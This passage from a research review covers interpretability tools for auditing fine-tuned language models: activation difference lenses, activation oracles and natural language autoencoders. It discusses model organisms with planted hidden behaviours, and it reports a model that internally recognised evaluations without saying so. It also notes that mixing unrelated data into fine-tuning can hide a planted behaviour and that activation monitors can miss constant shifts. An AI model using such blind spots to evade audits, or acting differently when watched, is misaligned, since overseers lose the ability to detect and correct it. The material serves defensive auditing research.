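The next step is to turn the five average vectors into words. One tool, the logit lens, treats a vector as the model's final residual stream and lists the tokens it would make most likely. Another, Patchscope, inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt of words repeated in pairs and records which token the model predicts next. Patchscope worked better. For an organism trained on false facts about baking cakes, Patchscope's top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". Between 20% and 80% of the top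 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the type of organism and the model. These percentages are slightly high because they come from whichever of the five positions gave the most relevant tokens.

The auditor also uses the vectors for steering. Minder and colleagues added each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered 20 ordinary requests, using the highest strength that kept the text coherent. One model, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With steering, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your return.

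Finally, an investigating agent (GPT-5) receives the token lists and the steered and unsteered answers. It forms a hypothesis about the fine-tuning and may test it by sending prompts to both models. Another language model grades the agent's description against the true answer, from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally means the agent found the broad topic, and higher grades require specific details.

The 33 model organisms were made from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Of these organisms, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on bad advice about a narrow topic, and six concealed a secret word in a guessing game. The remaining one had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

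| Agent | Prompts it could send | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL results | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents without ADL results still received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. They did well on the guessing-game organisms, whose answers openly reveal the game, and badly on most others. The paper's claim that ADL is over 30 times better at finding specific details compares 30% with 1%. Success on one organism in 33 would be 3%, so that ratio depends on almost no successes in the comparison group. The difference in finding the broad topic is more informative. ADL also remained the strongest influence on the grades when the researchers used a different agent and different graders.

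### Why the traces are there, and when they disappear

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the original model's activation:

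$$\tilde h = h^{\mathrm{ft}} + \frac{\bar\delta\cdot(h^{\mathrm{orig}} - h^{\mathrm{ft}})}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\,\bar\delta$$

In all three models they tried, this made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. The Qwen and Llama models got better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the constant were overfitted. The Gemma model got slightly worse at it, but the effect was similar when the researchers made the same replacement along control directions. Fine-tuning had probably changed that model's activations so much that replacing any part of them with the original model's was disruptive.

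ADL has two serious limits as an audit. First, it needs the original model or a close relative for comparison. For false-fact organisms in two models, the agent did about as well when ADL used the version from before chat training. Second, ADL can't find a tendency the original model already had, because that tendency cancels out in the comparison.

Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning is the other limit, because it mostly removes the signal. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above grade 2. Some of the models also learned the false facts less well, so part of the reduction may reflect weaker learning. This was most noticeable in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces fell to the baseline with the smallest addition.

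Broad chat training left few or no detectable traces, and training on a moderately narrow domain left partial ones. Minder and colleagues conclude that the model organisms are unrealistically easy to read, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when creating new ones. A developer could do the same to hide a planted behaviour. An ADL result can therefore be good evidence that something is there, but finding nothing isn't reassuring. A related problem appeared with the vectors fitted to image models, which reproduced a large change in behaviour that the average difference mostly failed to reproduce.

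### Activation oracles

ADL needs a separate search for the right steering strength on each model. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler way to read a difference vector. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Its training tasks include answering questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

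The researchers replaced ADL with the oracle in the agent's toolkit. They gave the oracle difference vectors, which it had never seen in training, and asked it to describe what was happening in "this text". They tested six organisms whose training data was half bad advice and half ordinary chats. Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, so they typically identified the topic. Higher grades may not have been possible, because only one of the six organisms showed misalignment outside its topic. The result is still encouraging, because mixing in that much other data hadn't completely removed the topic.

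An oracle's answer doesn't tell the auditor how large a shift is. Before the oracle reads a vector $v$, the method scales it to match the length of the activation $h$ that it is added to:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

A difference of length 0.01 and one of length 10 therefore reach the oracle at the same strength. The oracle also tends to answer even when it has little information, and Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong guesses. An auditor should first check the length of the difference. As a control, the auditor could also give the oracle the difference between the original model and a copy fine-tuned on harmless, varied data.

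### Descriptions without a question or a second model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which work on one activation from one model and don't require the analyst to ask a question. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. A verbalizer writes a short description of the activation, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. NLAs have no list of latents, so an analyst can't filter latents by how often they fire.

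This doesn't guarantee that the descriptions include constants. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction quality as

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always predicting the average gives a score of 0, and their trained NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. The reconstructor ends in a learned linear map with a bias, which can supply the average without any help from the text. The verbalizer thus has little to gain from describing something that all of its training activations share. An SAE's decoder bias hides constants from the list of latents in much the same way.

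A constant can still show up in a verbalizer's descriptions if it wasn't in the activations the verbalizer was trained on. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned four models to hint at a secret word without saying it, making three versions of each model with a different word for each version. Verbalizers trained only on the original models then described the activations of the 12 fine-tuned versions, and the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

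They then looked only at the chat template and the user's message, which were identical for the three organisms made from the same model. The verbalizer named the organism's own word at 12% to 25% of these positions and another organism's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from how fine-tuning changed the activations. This is good evidence that a verbalizer can pick up content that is absent from the text. The content may not have been constant, though, because the prompts asked for the secret and may have made the models represent it. Running the same verbalizers on unrelated web texts, as in ADL, would test whether it was constant.

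Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar in the organism that exploits reward-model biases. Their NLA started as a copy of the organism, which had been trained on the fictional study behind those biases, but they trained the NLA itself on general text that didn't include the study. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, the NLA's descriptions mentioned reward-model biases even on generic prompts, and sometimes named the study. Earlier work had found that the organism's bias latent was active on every chat prompt tested but rarely on ordinary text. About 95% of the NLA's training text was ordinary text, so the latent would still have varied across the training data. Descriptions from an NLA trained mostly on chats might mention the biases less. The descriptions also depended on the layer. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions that mentioned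 specific biases but not the general idea of reward-model bias.

In a full audit of this organism, agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the organism's training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help. The researchers had extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals as well as from training documents. This change seems fair, but it probably favours a tool that puts such evidence into words.

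Some content is constant only within a set of tests. If a model represents every test prompt as a test, comparing test prompts with one another cancels out that representation, but comparing them with prompts from real use can reveal it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of many transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6, and flagged a transcript if any description indicated that the model thought it was being evaluated. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being evaluated. They also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

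### How far to trust the descriptions

NLAs often make false claims about the text. Their broad themes are more reliable than their names or quotations, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Recurrence is less useful for finding constants, because phrases the verbalizer habitually produces would recur too. Comparing organisms on identical text, as Torrielli and colleagues did, is a much better control.

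Longer training doesn't reliably reduce the false claims that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) make. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that extended training can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks. They reduced false claims with extensions, some of which let the NLA use several layers and positions at once.

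Tokens with massive activations are a particular problem. In five of the 14 combinations of model and dataset that Torrielli and colleagues studied, their best single signal for choosing a token always selected one of these, and the description there was never relevant to the audit. The activation may still have contained something relevant. Suppose fine-tuning adds a shift of length 5 at every token. The shift is 10% of the activation's length at an ordinary token where that length is 50, but less than 0.2% at a token with massive activations where it is 3,000. NLAs scale every activation to a standard length, so at the second token the verbalizer would receive almost no trace of the shift.

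Compute also limits how much an auditor can read. Anthropic's NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each activation, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Torrielli and colleagues could avoid most of this computation by using the structure of the chat to choose which positions to read. Reading 5% of positions preserved at least 95.8% of the audit's success rate on three datasets and 81.3% on a fourth, which contained lies spread over whole conversations.

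Despite these problems, developers increasingly need tools that read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text for an ordinary monitor to check. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Such a monitor could still miss a constant if its operators set the alarm so that normal traffic rarely triggers it, because a tendency present in all normal traffic then becomes part of the baseline.

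### Further checks

A description can suggest what a constant is about, but an auditor has to intervene on the model to find out whether the constant affects behaviour. The table lists five checks. Those marked as proposals extrapolate from existing experiments, and how well they would work is unknown.

| Check | What it would show | Control | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the share of influence that passes through errors, biases and dense latents | How much of an explanation depends on the background | Non-dense latents with similar total activation | Low, once a graph exists | Done for errors; a proposal for biases and dense latents |
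| Restore filtered latents, tokens or nodes and repeat the analysis | Whether the filter changed the conclusion | The same number of items, chosen at random | One more run of the analysis | Done for pruning thresholds; a proposal for frequency filters in safety audits |
| Compare zero ablation, mean ablation and another model's mean | Whether the constant affects refusals or honesty | The same swap along other directions that the model uses | A set of behavioural tests for each condition | Done mainly for text prediction; a proposal for systematic safety tests |
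| Probe the dense subspace and the error separately | Whether they contain information about, for example, harmful intent | Shuffled labels and a non-dense subspace of equal size | Labelled examples and simple classifiers | Done for activations with and without the error; a proposal for the separate parts |
| Audit organisms whose planted property is a constant shift | How often a method finds a constant that is known to be there | Unmodified models and organisms with a harmless shift | Training one vector per organism, plus the audits | Suitable vectors exist; a proposal as a blind test |

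**Influence shares.** Completeness and replacement scores already cover the reconstruction errors. An analyst could add a node for each bias and treat it as a path endpoint, like prompt tokens and errors. Dense latents lie in the middle of paths, so the analyst would report the share of influence that passes through at least one of them. The shares can overlap and needn't add up to 100%. A low share wouldn't show that the always-active components are unimportant, because a graph with frozen attention and normalisation leaves out the main effects of attention sinks and massive activations.

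An auditor who restores filtered items has to keep the total amount of material constant. An auditing model can do poorly with a long list of latents, so adding 20 dense ones could make an audit worse just by lengthening the list. The auditor could avoid this by replacing 20 of the listed latents with dense ones in one run and with random ones in another.

Zero ablation can reveal that a model depends on a constant, but mean ablation can't because it leaves the constant in place. Swapping in the mean from another model tests whether the difference between the two models' constants matters, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

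The closest existing experiment is the swap Minder and colleagues made along $\bar\delta$, although they copied the original model's activation at each token rather than using its mean activation, and measured only text prediction. Their control, the difference between two of the model's real activations on chat data, would also work for an audit. It is better than a random direction, which the model may hardly use. For a safety audit, the test set should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise appear to have improved.

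A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets an auditor divide each activation into the contributions of dense latents and other latents, the decoder bias, and the error. Separate probes on the dense part and the error could show whether either contains information about harmful intent. A probe can't use a strictly constant component, such as the decoder bias, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, because its value is the same on both. If a probe succeeds, the auditor still has to test whether the model uses the information, by removing that part of the activation and checking whether the model's refusals change.

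**Organisms with a constant shift.** Researchers have trained single vectors that change a model's behaviour, and they could turn these into test cases by storing each vector as a bias in a copy of the model. ADL should find such a shift easily when it has the original model, because the average difference between the two models' activations at that point is the shift itself. Withholding the original would make the test more informative. Testing vectors of different strengths, down to one that leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, would show how large a constant must be before each method finds it.

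### One audit, step by step

The refusal-score example shows how to combine these checks. The model refuses when $s = c + v$ is above 0, where $v$ depends on the request and $c$ is constant. Suppose $c$ is 0 in the original model and fine-tuning has lowered it to −1.9. As before, the fine-tuned model passes both the usual behavioural tests and a check that contrasts openly harmful requests with ordinary ones.

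An auditor with access to the original compares the two models on the same unrelated requests and finds an average difference of −1.9. In a real network, this difference would be a vector, which the auditor could read with ADL or an activation oracle and might find words connected with compliance. But some vectors that researchers have trained to change behaviour aren't readable, so the auditor should go on to the swap even if the words make no sense.

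The table adds two harder kinds of request, a disguised harmful request ($v = 1.5$) and a harmless request that sounds dangerous ($v = -0.5$).

| Request | Fine-tuned model | $c$ set to its own mean | $c$ set to the original model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 0.1, refuses | 0.1, refuses | 2, refuses |
| Harmful in disguise | −0.4, complies | −0.4, complies | 1.5, refuses |
| Harmless but sounds dangerous | −2.4, complies | −2.4, complies | −0.5, complies |
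| Ordinary | −3.9, complies | −3.9, complies | −2, complies |

Mean ablation changes nothing, as expected for a constant. The swap changes the decision only on disguised harmful requests. An auditor who tested only openly harmful and ordinary requests would see the same decisions under every ablation and could wrongly conclude that $c$ doesn't matter. Measuring scores instead of decisions would avoid this. In a real model, the auditor could measure how much more likely the first word of a refusal is than the first word of a compliant answer.

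Zero ablation would give the same numbers as the swap here, but only because the original model's constant is zero. If that constant were 0.5, zero ablation would raise the score on openly harmful requests to 2, while the swap would raise it to 2.5.

The auditor can then find out where $c$ comes from by swapping in the original's mean for one component at a time. Suppose changing a bias raises the score by 0.4 and changing a dense latent raises it by 1.5, which together account for the whole difference of 1.9. In a real network the effects may not add up, because one component can change how another works, so the auditor should also swap them together. Making the same swap along control directions would show whether any change of that size has a similar effect.

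Without the original model, the auditor can't measure the difference or make the swap, but can still measure how close the model is to complying. The auditor can disguise harmful requests more and more heavily until the model answers, or steer the model gradually towards compliance and record the smallest push that changes its decision. For an openly harmful request, that push is 0.1 in the fine-tuned model and 2 in the original. The auditor would need results from other models to judge whether 0.1 is unusually small. The same test would work even if the original model also had $c = -1.9$, although the average difference would then be zero and the swap would change nothing.
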